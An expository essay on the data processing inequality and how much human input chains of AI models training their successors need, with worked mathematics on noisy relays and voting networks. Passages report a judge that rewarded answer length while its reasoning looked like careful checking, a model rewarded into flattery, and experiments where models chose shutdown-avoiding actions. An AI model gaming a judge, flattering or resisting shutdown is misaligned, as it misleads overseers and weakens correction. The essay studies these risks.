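# The data processing inequality and human re-anchoring in chains of AI supervision

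## The inequality and the chain of supervision

Developers of AI language models often use one model to train or grade the next. In a simple version, a company pays people to read pairs of answers and mark the better one. Model 1 learns from those marks, then marks a much larger set of new answers. Model 2 learns from model 1's marks, then marks answers to train model 3, and so on. Each model in the sequence is one generation. People take part only at the start, but the company wants the tenth generation to respect human values at least as well as the first.

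The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that when each step in a chain works only from the previous step's output, no step can hold more information about the starting point than the one before it. In a chain of AI supervision, information about human values can therefore stay level or fall from one generation to the next, but it can rise only with input from outside the chain. Anyone who builds such a chain has to decide how much human input to add, how often, and in what form. The theorem does not settle those amounts, which depend on how much information each step loses and on what the outside input contains. For most real systems, only experiments can determine them.

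### How human judgment gets into a model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. That text contains a great deal of information about what people value, but the pretrained model does not yet behave like an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B after pretraining alone. When prompted for the US president in 2006, the model gives George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

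In the next stage, instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on sample requests paired with good responses until it reliably answers questions. Preference training follows. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human labellers choose between answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. So even in ordinary RLHF, the language model learns from a model of the labellers' choices rather than directly from the labellers.

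AI feedback adds another step by replacing the people who compare answers with a model, called the judge. Price is a large part of its appeal. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026, and one from a strong AI model less than a cent. The best-known early form is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a model applies them, first to revise its own answers and then to choose between pairs of answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the opposite. That trade is worrying for a chain of models because using many labels tends to cancel out random errors but not a consistent bias.

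### Entropy, mutual information and Markov chains

Information theory measures information as a reduction in uncertainty, so it needs a measure of uncertainty first. That measure is entropy. For a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

in units of bits. A yes/no question whose answers are equally likely has an entropy of 1 bit. If 99 people in 100 would answer yes, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, because there is so little left to find out.

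Now let Y be something that may bear on X, such as a written record of it. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has seen Y. The mutual information is the difference, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines as

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

It is never negative, it comes out the same with X and Y swapped, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

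Suppose a person is equally likely to approve or disapprove of some act, and a labeller records the verdict but gets it wrong 10% of the time. The verdict starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Once a reader sees the label, the remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits, so the label carries about 0.53 bits. Almost half the information is lost when a tenth of the labels are wrong, because the reader cannot tell which ones are wrong.

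Suppose instead that the labeller gets every verdict wrong. The mutual information goes back up to a full bit, because anyone who knows that the labels are always wrong can flip them and recover the truth. Mutual information measures what a reader could in principle recover, not whether a model that holds the information acts on it. High mutual information with human values is therefore necessary for a faithful model but not sufficient.

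Three quantities X, Y and Z form a Markov chain, written X → Y → Z, if X and Z are independent once Y is known. For example, a Russian novel, its French edition and an English translation form a Markov chain if the English translator works only from the French. The translator can only guess at whatever the French edition lost. If the translator also consults the Russian original, the three texts no longer form a Markov chain in that order, and the argument that follows does not apply to them.

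### The theorem and its proof

For any Markov chain X → Y → Z, the data processing inequality states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof takes a few lines. It rests on the chain rule, which splits the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X into what one of them carries and what the other adds. The split works in either order:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

Here I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already has Y. In a Markov chain X → Y → Z this term is zero, which leaves I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

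Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the same proof to machine learning, with X as the task, Y as the training data and Z as the trained model. They also explain why randomness in training, such as random starting points and random sampling of answers, doesn't change the bound. This randomness can produce new candidates, but it is independent of X and so carries no information about X.

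The two sides are equal when I(X;Y|Z) = 0, that is, when Z keeps all the information in Y about X. Statisticians call such a Z a sufficient statistic, and it can be a summary far smaller than Y. Tulsiani gives the example of a coin with one of two possible biases. After any number of tosses, the count of heads holds as much information about the bias as the full record of the tosses, although it omits their order.

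The theorem proves only that information cannot increase, though people often quote it as though it proved decay. A chain of perfect copies satisfies it with equality at every link and loses nothing over a thousand links. Proving that information must decrease requires further facts about the links. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, work out when noise in a link makes the loss strict; over many links such losses compound. Li and colleagues accept that preservation is the best possible outcome when a model trains on its own output with no outside signal, and add that limited samples, limited capacity and approximation errors typically cause loss. That second claim is plausible, but it concerns how training goes in practice and needs its own evidence.

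Performance can improve even when the inequality prevents any gain in information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that extra computation can improve access to what fixed data already imply without violating the inequality. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues ran 15 rounds of self-training on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using the majority vote among its own answers as the label for each mathematics question. Accuracy on held-out questions rose until round 4, levelled off, and declined from round 9. A rise like the early one does not contradict the theorem, since a model can get better at using what it already contains. A few rounds of improving scores are therefore poor evidence that a chain is taking in new information.

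### From human values to model 2

Write V for human values, L for the labels people give, and M₁ and M₂ for the first two models. If each depends only on the one before, they form the chain V → L → M₁ → M₂, and two applications of the inequality give

I(V;M₂) ≤ I(V;M₁) ≤ I(V;L).

Treating V as a random quantity means imagining a range of values that people might have had, assigning each a probability, and asking how well the labels or the model identify the real ones. Nobody can do that calculation for human values as a whole, so any figure in bits comes from a toy case, and only the direction of the inequality carries over to real systems. L has to include all the human material that went into model 1, including the pretraining text. Model 2 usually gets human text of its own as well, and then the simple chain no longer describes it.

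The right-hand end of the inequality is the information that the labels carry about human values. It caps what every later generation can carry, and the labels may not match the values exactly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this mismatch. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, and ten of them came back three days later to judge the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight.

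A rough conversion into bits assumes that each person had a settled preference and that each session misreported it with the same independent probability e. Two reports agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − e)² + e² = 0.68, which gives e = 20%. A single judgment with that error rate carries about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1, roughly half as much as the labeller with the 10% error rate provided. This figure is only an illustration, because ten people are too few for a reliable estimate and a tie in the second session would count as a change of mind.

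Different people agree with one another at rates near that 68%. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collects earlier studies that found 73–77% agreement on text summaries and 63% on whether an answer is helpful and harmless. Both error and honest disagreement lower these rates, but only error counts as a misreading of someone's values.

More labels can make up for much of this. If three independent judgments each have a 20% error rate, their majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time. The inequality's cap applies to the whole set of labels, so a model that pools thousands of them can be right more often than any single labeller without violating it. However, pooling only reduces errors that the labels don't share.

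*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two sets of human ratings on 100-point scales. In one, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is an extreme case, picked from repeats that already disagreed, and about 80% of near-identical pairs in that dataset received scores less than 15 points apart. The other dataset is more troubling because the less consistent raters also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If inconsistent raters are biased in one direction like this, collecting more labels from the same mix of people reproduces the bias.

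Ghafouri and colleagues also raise a deeper objection, about V itself. People often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and on some questions they have none at all. In these cases there is no fixed V for their answers to measure, even noisily. The calculation above assumed settled preferences, an assumption that is weakest for contested moral questions.

### Three routes of re-anchoring

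Re-anchoring means bringing human judgment back into the chain after the start. Li and colleagues give the inequality that governs it. If S stands for whatever enters from outside while generation t trains generation t + 1, then

I(V;Mₜ₊₁) ≤ I(V;Mₜ) + I(V;S|Mₜ).

The last term is the information about human values that S contains and the current model lacks. A few labels on questions the model gets wrong may raise the ceiling considerably, even though a thousand labels it could have predicted perfectly would not raise it at all. The formula gives only the possible improvement, which training still has to achieve.

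Human judgment can re-enter the chain by three routes. One is fresh human input, meaning new labels, choices or corrections that people supply for the current generation. Only this route can cover situations nobody had thought of when the chain began, but developers have the strongest reason to ration it, because each label costs a dollar or more.

Retained human data is cheaper. The developer keeps older human text, labels or written principles and reuses them in every generation. This data gains no new information after people produce it, but it can restore what a later generation has lost and supply what earlier generations never absorbed.

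With direct human oversight, people inspect a model or its training and can correct or reject it. The number of bits in their verdict doesn't measure how much is at stake. A yes or no carries at most 1 bit, and if reviewers approve 99 models out of 100, the average verdict carries at most about 0.08 bits. Yet the one rejection may stop a badly flawed model from training all its successors. A rejection also lets the developer go back to an earlier generation, which a label cannot do by itself.

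Real systems combine the routes, and it is not always obvious which one is responsible for the result. The principles in Constitutional AI are retained human data. The developer can keep their wording fixed for any number of generations, but the model that interprets it changes with each one.

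## When AI training is a closed chain and when it is not

The data processing inequality rules out a gain in information only when each model learns only from the one before it. Li and colleagues call such training information-closed. Training is information-open if it also uses a signal that carries information about the target beyond what the model already has. The same chain can be open for one target, such as mathematics, and closed for another, such as human values.

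### The closed loop

Let X be the target of training, which may be human values or something narrower, such as correct arithmetic. Let Zₜ be the model at generation t, and Dₜ the data it produces for its successor. In a closed loop the developer trains the next model on Dₜ alone, which gives the Markov chain

X → Zₜ → Dₜ → Zₜ₊₁.

The data depend on X only through the model that wrote them, and the next model depends on X only through the data. Applying the inequality at both steps gives I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Dₜ) ≤ I(X;Zₜ), and so

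I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ).

The same holds at every generation, so the tenth model cannot hold more information about X than the model that started the loop. This is true even if the model grades its own answers and keeps only the best, because the grades also come from Zₜ. A panel of models can pool its members' information, but the bound then applies to the panel as a whole.

### Adding an outside signal

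Now suppose that a signal S also shapes the training. It might be a batch of human labels, the result of running some code, or the verdicts of a judge that the developer has frozen. The next model now depends on X through Zₜ and S together. The chain becomes X → (Zₜ, S) → Zₜ₊₁, and the inequality gives I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ,S). The chain rule splits the right-hand side into what the model already has and what the signal adds:

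I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S|Zₜ).

This is the previous section's bound on re-anchoring, with a general target in place of human values. If S adds nothing to Zₜ, the last term is zero and the bound reduces to the closed-loop result.

This is why S must not change freely with the model. If the developer replaces the judge at each generation with a copy of the current model, then S depends only on Zₜ and chance, so it adds no information about X beyond what Zₜ already contains. The chain is then closed again, even though the training pipeline still includes a judge. Li and colleagues saw a judge drift in this way when they trained it repeatedly on its own verdicts.

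A signal S can depend on the model and still be useful, as long as something besides the model and chance helps determine it. For example, people can correct the current model's mistakes. If people supply 5% of the labels and the current model supplies the rest, only the human 5% can add new information, however many labels there are.

Freezing the signal prevents drift, but a frozen signal eventually runs out. If S is the same in every generation, then every later model derives from Z₀, S and chance, so for every t

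I(X;Zₜ) ≤ I(X;Z₀) + I(X;S|Z₀).

All the generations together cannot gain more than S added to the starting model. The same limit applies to retained human data, such as a fixed list of written principles.

### What a model learns from the signal

Even when a signal is informative, a model trained on it may learn the wrong part. Li and colleagues propose that a model learns whichever pattern in the signal is most efficient to learn. They support this with case studies and acknowledge that it does not follow from the data processing inequality.

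Their account favours coarse signals. Suppose a mathematics question has 1,000 acceptable proofs. A checker that accepts or rejects each attempt can convey up to 1 bit per attempt, if the model is right about half the time. A signal that reports only whether the attempt matches one particular reference proof would almost always return "no". If the model is equally likely to produce any of the 1,000, this signal conveys about 0.01 bits per attempt. The comparison somewhat understates the value of reference proofs, because in ordinary training the model sees the proof itself and gets far more information than a yes or no. But the model then also has to learn which of the 1,000 proofs the developer chose, which takes about 10 bits unrelated to correctness.

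The danger is that an irrelevant pattern may be coarser still. Li and colleagues trained a judge to recognise correct solutions in mathematics, code and logic. By accident, all the correct examples came from Google's Gemini models, which tend to write at length, and all the incorrect ones came from the terser MiMo models. The judge learned to detect length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stalled, and its written reasoning still looked like a careful check of the mathematics. Accuracy began to rise again once the team balanced the sources. The loop was open, because the labels supplied outside information about correctness, but a model trained on that judge's scores would probably still have learned to write longer answers.

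Random error did much less damage. The team had a different judge score 1,000 answers 16 times each against a list of requirements, and only 24% of the answers got the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times. Training with this judge still produced a model that did well on unfamiliar tasks.

### Where real chains take in something new

Each new generation of models usually gets human text of its own, which breaks the simple chain. Model collapse is the decline of models trained repeatedly on model output. The essayist Gwern (2025) argues in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that the results on model collapse don't apply to real training, because developers never throw out all their real data.

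Users also add information through private documents, unusual problems and complaints, some of which reach later models in text that users write with an AI's help and publish. Gwern also points out that an old model can preserve information that has disappeared elsewhere. For example, a model from 2020 can still approximate how people would have rated answers that year, even though nobody in 2025 could hire people to rate them that way. A developer who trains generation 10 partly on the outputs of generation 3 therefore breaks the Markov condition too, and may recover information that the generations in between lost.

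Tests and proof checkers are the most reliable outside signals, but they cover less. Passing a test shows that a program does what the test requires, but it is very little evidence of whether anyone should want it to. A chain that learns from such tests is open for programming but may be almost closed for values. Li and colleagues call the ability to verify answers the main bottleneck for synthetic data, and list "nuanced safety judgments" among the areas where reliable checks are hard to find. Written principles do concern values, but if the current generation of the model interprets them, part of the signal changes with the model.

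### Knowing what people value and learning to pursue it

A chain can lose both knowledge of what people value and the objective that training gives the model. Pretraining on human text can restore the knowledge, but the objective depends largely on later training, where the labels, reward models and judges may all descend from earlier generations of models.

Suppose the generation 5 judge slightly prefers flattering answers. The developer pretrains generation 6 from scratch on human text, which includes many criticisms of flattery, so the model can explain well why flattery is bad. But if the developer then rewards it with the old judge's scores, it learns to flatter. Although the model learned about human values directly from human text, the chain is still closed for its objective, because the old judge's scores add no new human input.

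Mutual information does not detect this failure, for the same reason that the labeller in the previous section scored a full bit despite getting every verdict wrong. A developer who has pretrained a new generation of models on fresh human text still needs to know where the reward came from.

In practice the two losses are hard to separate, because pretraining shapes a model's inclinations as well as its knowledge. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained several versions of a fairly small language model, varying only the material about AI. They prompted each version to act as an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, an acceptable action and a bad one that served goals such as avoiding shutdown. The version pretrained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI cut this to 31%. Adding documents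 about well-behaved AIs to the unfiltered text, as about 1% of the total, cut it to 9%. After identical further training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates were 34% for the ordinary version and 9% for the one with the added documents.

Pretraining can also help re-anchor the objective, but human text does not do this automatically. People have written a great deal about AIs that deceive and seize power, and Tice and colleagues found that this material makes a model more likely to choose such actions. Other models wrote the documents that helped most, following a specification from researchers, so the human contribution was the researchers' decision about what good behaviour was. The experiment measured only how models answered two-option questions, not how they acted. The main result also has an exception, since a version given extra documents about badly behaved AIs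 did worse than the ordinary version at first but better after further training.

### Zenil's argument against closed self-improvement

The strongest claims for the inequality concern AI systems that would improve themselves without limit. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, models a chain in which a fraction α of each generation's training data comes from the real world and the rest from the previous model. If α is a constant above zero and each model reproduces its training data perfectly, the chain converges on the true distribution. The starting model's weight is multiplied by 1 − α each generation, so with 10% real data it falls to about 12% after 20 generations.

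Because real models make errors, the value of α matters a great deal. Zenil tracks the average of the model's distribution. Each generation moves this average a fraction α of the way back towards the true average, then adds a new random error. For constant α, the long-run variance of the model's average is the variance of a single error divided by 1 − (1 − α)². That is about 5 times the single-error variance with 10% real data, and about 50 times with 1%. As α falls towards zero, this correction disappears and the average wanders at random. Zenil adds that models trained on finite samples of their own output lose variety, and uses the data processing inequality to argue that a closed loop cannot recover what it has lost.

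Zenil's mathematics supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that artificial general intelligence is not near without a different kind of learning. The mathematics describes a system whose supply of real data dwindles to nothing. Zenil includes this condition in the definition of autonomous self-improvement, but a system that keeps learning from experiments, users or tests could improve a great deal without meeting that definition. Zenil allows an exception for formal, executable environments, where a program can check each answer exactly. For other domains, the paper warns that a learned judge would degrade with the models and that models would learn to exploit a fixed but imperfect one. The second warning applies directly to the frozen judges that Li and colleagues recommend. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey, stays closer to the mathematics. It concludes that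 the known bounds permit limited self-refinement, but that open-ended improvement requires either continued outside grounding or a new architectural ingredient.

Zenil's proposed ingredient is a search for short computer programs that reproduce the data, on the principle that simple explanations are more likely to be true. Zenil claims that this escapes the inequality by bringing in outside information. Strictly speaking, it does not, because the list of possible programs is the same whatever the truth is, and so carries no information about it. A preference for simplicity is an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to draw certain conclusions when the data leave the answer open. It can lead to much better guesses when the truth is simple.

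### The reply from computation

Gwern's essay appeared before Zenil's paper and answers the general argument, in part by noting that people add information whenever they select, edit or comment on a model's output. Someone who picks one of 1,024 outputs adds up to 10 bits (log₂ 1,024 = 10), and adds all 10 only if no part of the choice was predictable. Some of those bits may not concern the person's values. If the person found half of the outputs equally good and picked one of those at random, the choice conveys only 1 bit about what the person likes.

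Gwern's other objection is that the inequality ignores computation. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so in Shannon's sense a record of expert games adds no information to the rules. But no real player can work out all their consequences, and a language model can learn to play well from games generated by Stockfish, a chess program. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without any human games.

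Two lines of research make this objection precise by measuring information relative to a learner with limited resources. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as the improvement in prediction that a given class of predictors can get from some data. An encrypted message and its decrypted text hold the same Shannon information for anyone with unlimited computing power, but decrypting the message raises the usable information for an ordinary reader, who could get almost none from the encrypted version.

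*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures the structure that a limited learner can extract from data. The definition covers every program that can model the data within a fixed computing time, and selects the one that minimizes the sum of two lengths in bits: the length of the program and the average length of the data when encoded using the program. The program's length is the data's epiplexity. The encoded data's length measures what still looks random to a learner with that much time.

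They tested the idea on rows of 64 on-or-off cells that change in steps according to a simple rule about neighbouring cells. Language models had to predict a row's state after 48 steps from its starting state. Under rule 15, the models learned the pattern quickly and had little more to find. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the results from random ones. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training went on because they found structure that took time to learn. All three rules are equally short, and the starting row fully determines the result, so applying the rule added no Shannon information in any of the three cases. Even so, rule 54 gave a limited learner more to learn than rule 15 did.

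The data processing inequality still holds, but it is a poor guide to how capable a closed loop can become, at least when the task's rules determine the right answers.

### Whether computation can settle questions of value

Some questions of value are like chess in this respect. Suppose a hospital's written principles require equal treatment, and a proposed booking system would in effect put patients without internet access at the back of the queue. The principles and the facts together imply a conflict, and a model that thinks longer is more likely to find it. In such cases, later generations of models could apply human values better than earlier ones without new human input.

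Other questions cannot be answered from the data. Suppose that every recorded human judgment fits two principles equally well, and the two disagree only about a new kind of case. Someone who has all the data still has 1 bit of uncertainty about which principle people hold. A model cannot reduce that uncertainty by computing on the data, because its output is only a processed version of the data. One answer about such a case from a person who is right 90% of the time would supply about half a bit. Epiplexity does not remove this limit since, according to Finzi and colleagues, it measures how much structure a learner extracts, whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task.

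The data can imply an answer even when a case is new. If they show how people reason about unfamiliar cases, a model might work out what those people would conclude about this one. But if people would form a preference only when asked, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest they often do, the data may not contain an answer, even implicitly.

The gap may extend even to questions with plentiful data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who can perfectly predict everything a person does. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a set of goals and a way of planning that turns goals into actions. They prove that any set of goals fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable way of planning. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes may enjoy smoking and be acting sensibly, or may want to stop and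 lack willpower. The behaviour even fits an extreme reading in which people want the opposite of what they seem to want and consistently fail to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out that last reading. A program that describes a person's real goals and planning needs only a small change to reverse both, so the two descriptions are about equally short. Some absurd explanations are shorter still, such as one in which the person has no goals and the planner just lists what to do. These results are partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, but they still count against using Zenil's search for short programs to recover human values. The search may work for physical laws, where simplicity has a good record, without showing whether a person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it.

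In practice, people infer one another's aims well enough because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Human text is full of these assumptions, and a language model pretrained on it probably learns many of them. The theorem therefore does not show that models cannot learn human values. But if the first generation of models has absorbed a wrong assumption about which human actions are mistakes, a later generation may not be able to detect it by studying the same behaviour for longer, so someone has to judge which interpretation is right.

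Human judgment also passes through a limited channel. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the data processing inequality to the people who give feedback, whose values shape an internal judgment, which then shapes a label. Suppose a person might hold any of 1,024 equally likely positions, and the label can convey at most 4 bits. By Cao's bound, any method of guessing the position from that label is wrong at least half the time. More labels from other people on other questions would not lower this minimum error rate. Several independent answers to the same question might lower it, as might giving the person more time to think if hurried judgment is the bottleneck.

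## Two mathematical chains: a noisy relay and a line of Bayesian learners

The data processing inequality limits how much information each generation can carry, but it doesn't give the rate of loss, which depends on what happens at each link. Two simple models make different assumptions about the links. In a noisy relay, each generation copies the one before with random mistakes, so the message fades into noise. In a line of Bayesian learners, each generation interprets what it receives in light of its own expectations, so the message drifts toward those expectations. Both have exact solutions, though neither is a realistic picture of a language model, and they require different kinds of human input.

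### A relay that sometimes flips the message

Suppose people either approve or disapprove of some act, with equal probability, and let the true verdict X₀ be +1 if they approve and −1 if they disapprove. Each generation copies its predecessor's verdict, but with probability δ it records the opposite. The mistakes at different links are independent.

The correlation between the true verdict and generation n's copy is the average value of the product X₀Xₙ. After one link, this product is +1 with probability 1 − δ and −1 with probability δ, so its average is 1 − 2δ. Call this number ρ. Each further link multiplies the product by another independent +1 or −1 with the same average. Averages of independent factors multiply, so the correlation after n links is ρⁿ, and the copy is wrong with probability

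eₙ = (1 − ρⁿ)/2.

| Links | Error, δ = 0.1 | Bits left, δ = 0.1 | Error, δ = 0.01 | Bits left, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 | 1% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 | 2% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 34% | 0.08 | 5% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.008 | 9% | 0.56 |
| 20 | 49% | 0.0001 | 17% | 0.35 |

At first, the links' error rates nearly add up. Later, some new mistakes undo old ones, and the overall error rate levels off at 50%, no better than a coin toss. The correlation halves about every 3 links when each link gets 1 judgment in 10 wrong (δ = 0.1), and about every 34 links when each gets 1 in 100 wrong (δ = 0.01). A developer who plans for ten generations needs to know the error rate per link, because almost no information is left at the end when δ is 0.1, and more than half is left when δ is 0.01.

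### Contraction factors

A strong data processing inequality adds a rate to the basic theorem. For a link from X to Y, consider every possible source U that reaches Y only through X, and take the largest possible ratio of I(U;Y) to I(U;X). This is the link's contraction factor, η, and by definition

I(U;Y) ≤ η I(U;X).

If η is below 1, each link loses at least a fraction 1 − η of the information that reaches it, so at most ηⁿ of the original information remains after n such links.

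Polyanskiy and Wu give the factor for the relay's link as (1 − 2δ)², or ρ², which is 0.64 when δ is 0.1 and 0.96 when δ is 0.01. The square appears because a weak correlation c carries about 0.72c² bits, so a link that multiplies the correlation by ρ multiplies the bits by ρ². Early links lose more than the factor requires. At δ = 0.1, the first link leaves 0.53 of the original bit rather than 0.64. The proportion that survives each link is highest when little information is left, so the factor describes the later links of a long chain better than the early ones.

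A link has η equal to 1, meaning it does not contract, if there are two messages that the receiver never confuses. A chain of such links can preserve that distinction forever. Ahlswede and Gács proved in 1976 that any other link with a finite set of messages has η below 1. In a chain of AI judges, this suggests that verdicts so clear that no model ever gets them wrong would last indefinitely, while borderline verdicts would decay. An average error rate across all questions would not show this difference.

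The kind of mistake matters as well as its frequency. If a link loses the message 10% of the time but leaves a visible blank instead of a wrong answer, its contraction factor is 0.9. After ten such links, 35% of the original bit remains, compared with 0.8% for links that flip 10% of messages without marking the errors. A judge that marked its doubtful cases as unknown and passed the blanks on would therefore lose far less information than one that guessed, but only if it could tell which cases were doubtful.

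Polyanskiy and Wu also extend the calculation from single chains to networks, using a method drawn from Evans and Schulman's work on circuits built from unreliable parts. The method removes the last node of the network, bounds what that node could have added, and repeats. The resulting bound is that the proportion of information the whole network passes on cannot exceed the probability that an unbroken path from the source would survive if each node were deleted at random with probability 1 − η.

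For a single chain of n nodes, that probability is ηⁿ, as before. It is higher for two nodes that read the source in parallel, because only one of them has to survive. At δ = 0.1, the bound rises from 64% for one node to 1 − 0.36², or 87%, for two. Redundancy can therefore offset noise up to a point.

### Adding people to the relay

The relay can also include re-anchoring. The formulas that follow are a worked illustration and not a published result. Suppose a model holds many separate value judgments. In each generation the developer picks a random share r of them and asks people again. The new human readings have correlation a with the true values. The model copies the remaining judgments from its predecessor, which multiplies their correlation by ρ. If cₜ is the average correlation in generation t, then

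cₜ₊₁ = ra + (1 − r)ρcₜ.

The average settles at the value that this equation leaves unchanged:

c = ra / (1 − (1 − r)ρ).

It converges to the steady state from any starting point, because its distance from that state is multiplied by (1 − r)ρ, and so shrinks, in each generation. This contraction is useful because it reduces old errors along with old information. Polyanskiy and Wu mention an earlier application of the same idea, in which Boyen and Koller showed that the errors from repeatedly approximating a calculation stay bounded because each step also shrinks earlier errors.

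Solving for r gives the share of judgments that people have to re-read to hold the correlation at c:

r = c(1 − ρ)/(a − cρ).

A target of c = 0.9 means that 5% of the model's judgments are wrong. The required shares are as follows.

| Link | Perfect human readings, a = 1 | a = 0.95 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.8 (10% flips) | 64% | 78% | 100% |
| ρ = 0.98 (1% flips) | 15% | 26% | 100% |

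Better links greatly reduce the human work required, but the accuracy of the human readings matters almost as much. With the better link, readings that are wrong only 2.5% of the time (a correlation of 0.95) raise the share that people must re-read from 15% to 26%. If the readings are only as accurate as the target, people must re-read everything in every generation, and if they are less accurate, the target cannot be met.

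Single human labels are often worse than that. A labeller who is wrong 20% of the time has a correlation of only 0.6. If nine such labellers judge each question and their errors are independent, their majority is wrong about 2% of the time. This gives a = 0.96 and a required share of 23%, which averages roughly two labels per judgment per generation when the judgments that nobody re-reads are included.

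The schedule also matters. With ρ = 0.98 and perfect readings, the developer could re-read everything once every six generations. The correlation would start at 1 and fall to 0.98⁵, or 0.904, just before the next re-reading, never dropping below the target. The developer would re-read an average of 17% of the judgments per generation, slightly more than the 15% for random re-reading, but the average correlation would be 0.95 instead of 0.90.

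Random selection does worse because it sometimes picks judgments that people checked one generation ago and leaves a few unchecked for twenty generations or more. A rotation that re-reads the sixth of the judgments that have gone longest without a check takes as much checking as the periodic scheme and reaches the same average of 0.95, but holds it in every generation. If the target is an average of 0.9, a rotation through one-eleventh of the judgments per generation is enough.

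These percentages are not estimates of how many human labels a real system would need. The relay treats each judgment as an isolated fact, but a language model generalises, so one correction may fix many related judgments or make some of them worse. The formula also assumes that human errors are random rather than caused by a shared bias.

### Voting without going back to the source

A message can survive even if nobody consults people again, provided that each generation contains many copies of it. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, analyse a layered network in which the source sends one bit to the first layer. Each node in a later layer reads a fixed number of randomly chosen nodes in the previous layer. Each reading flips independently with probability δ, and the node adopts the majority value of its readings. No node beyond the first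 layer has access to the source.

With three inputs per node, the majority of a layer still indicates the original bit at any depth if δ is below 1/6 and the layers are wide enough. The error rate then stays a fixed distance below 50%. If δ is above 1/6, the bit is eventually lost unless the layers grow exponentially.

A short calculation shows where 1/6 comes from. Let the share of wrong nodes in a layer be ½ − x, so that x measures the layer's advantage over guessing. After the noise, each reading is wrong with probability ½ − ρx, and a majority of three readings is wrong with probability

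½ − (3/2)ρx + 2(ρx)³.

When x is small, the last term hardly matters, so each layer multiplies the advantage by 3ρ/2. This factor is greater than 1 when ρ exceeds 2/3, or equivalently when δ is below 1/6. A small advantage then grows until the cubic term stops it. If δ is above 1/6, the advantage shrinks at every layer. At δ = 0.1, the share of wrong nodes in a large layer settles at about 6%, while the simple relay with the same noise reaches 45% after ten links.

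A layer as a whole still never gains information about the source, but voting uses the agreement among its nodes to correct recent mistakes before they build up.

The noise threshold rises with the number of inputs. It is 23% for five inputs and approaches 50% as the number grows. Two inputs are enough if the layers alternate between AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR, which outputs 1 when at least one is. The threshold is then about 9%. For three inputs, Makur and colleagues use Evans and Schulman's result to show that no rule can preserve the bit when the noise is above 21%, unless the layers grow exponentially. They conjecture that no rule does better than taking the majority.

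The theorem also requires the layers to get wider, at least in proportion to the logarithm of their depth. Flipping a reading 10% of the time is equivalent to replacing it with a fair coin toss 20% of the time. Every layer therefore has some chance that coin tosses replace all its readings at once and erase the message, and in an endless network of fixed width this is certain to happen eventually. For a layer of five nodes with three inputs each, the chance is 0.2¹⁵, or about 1 in 30 billion, which is negligible over ten or a hundred generations. In practice, small layers are limited by the chance that most of their few nodes are wrong at the same time.

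Whether the bit survives also depends on how the nodes are connected. In a branching tree, each node reads only one predecessor, so it cannot take a vote among several inputs. For the bit to survive at δ = 0.1, each node needs more than about 1.6 successors on average, so the layers have to grow exponentially. *Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs* (2018), an earlier version of the same paper, considers a two-dimensional grid in which each node reads two fixed neighbours. If every node outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, or every node outputs 1 only when the inputs differ, the bit disappears at any noise level.

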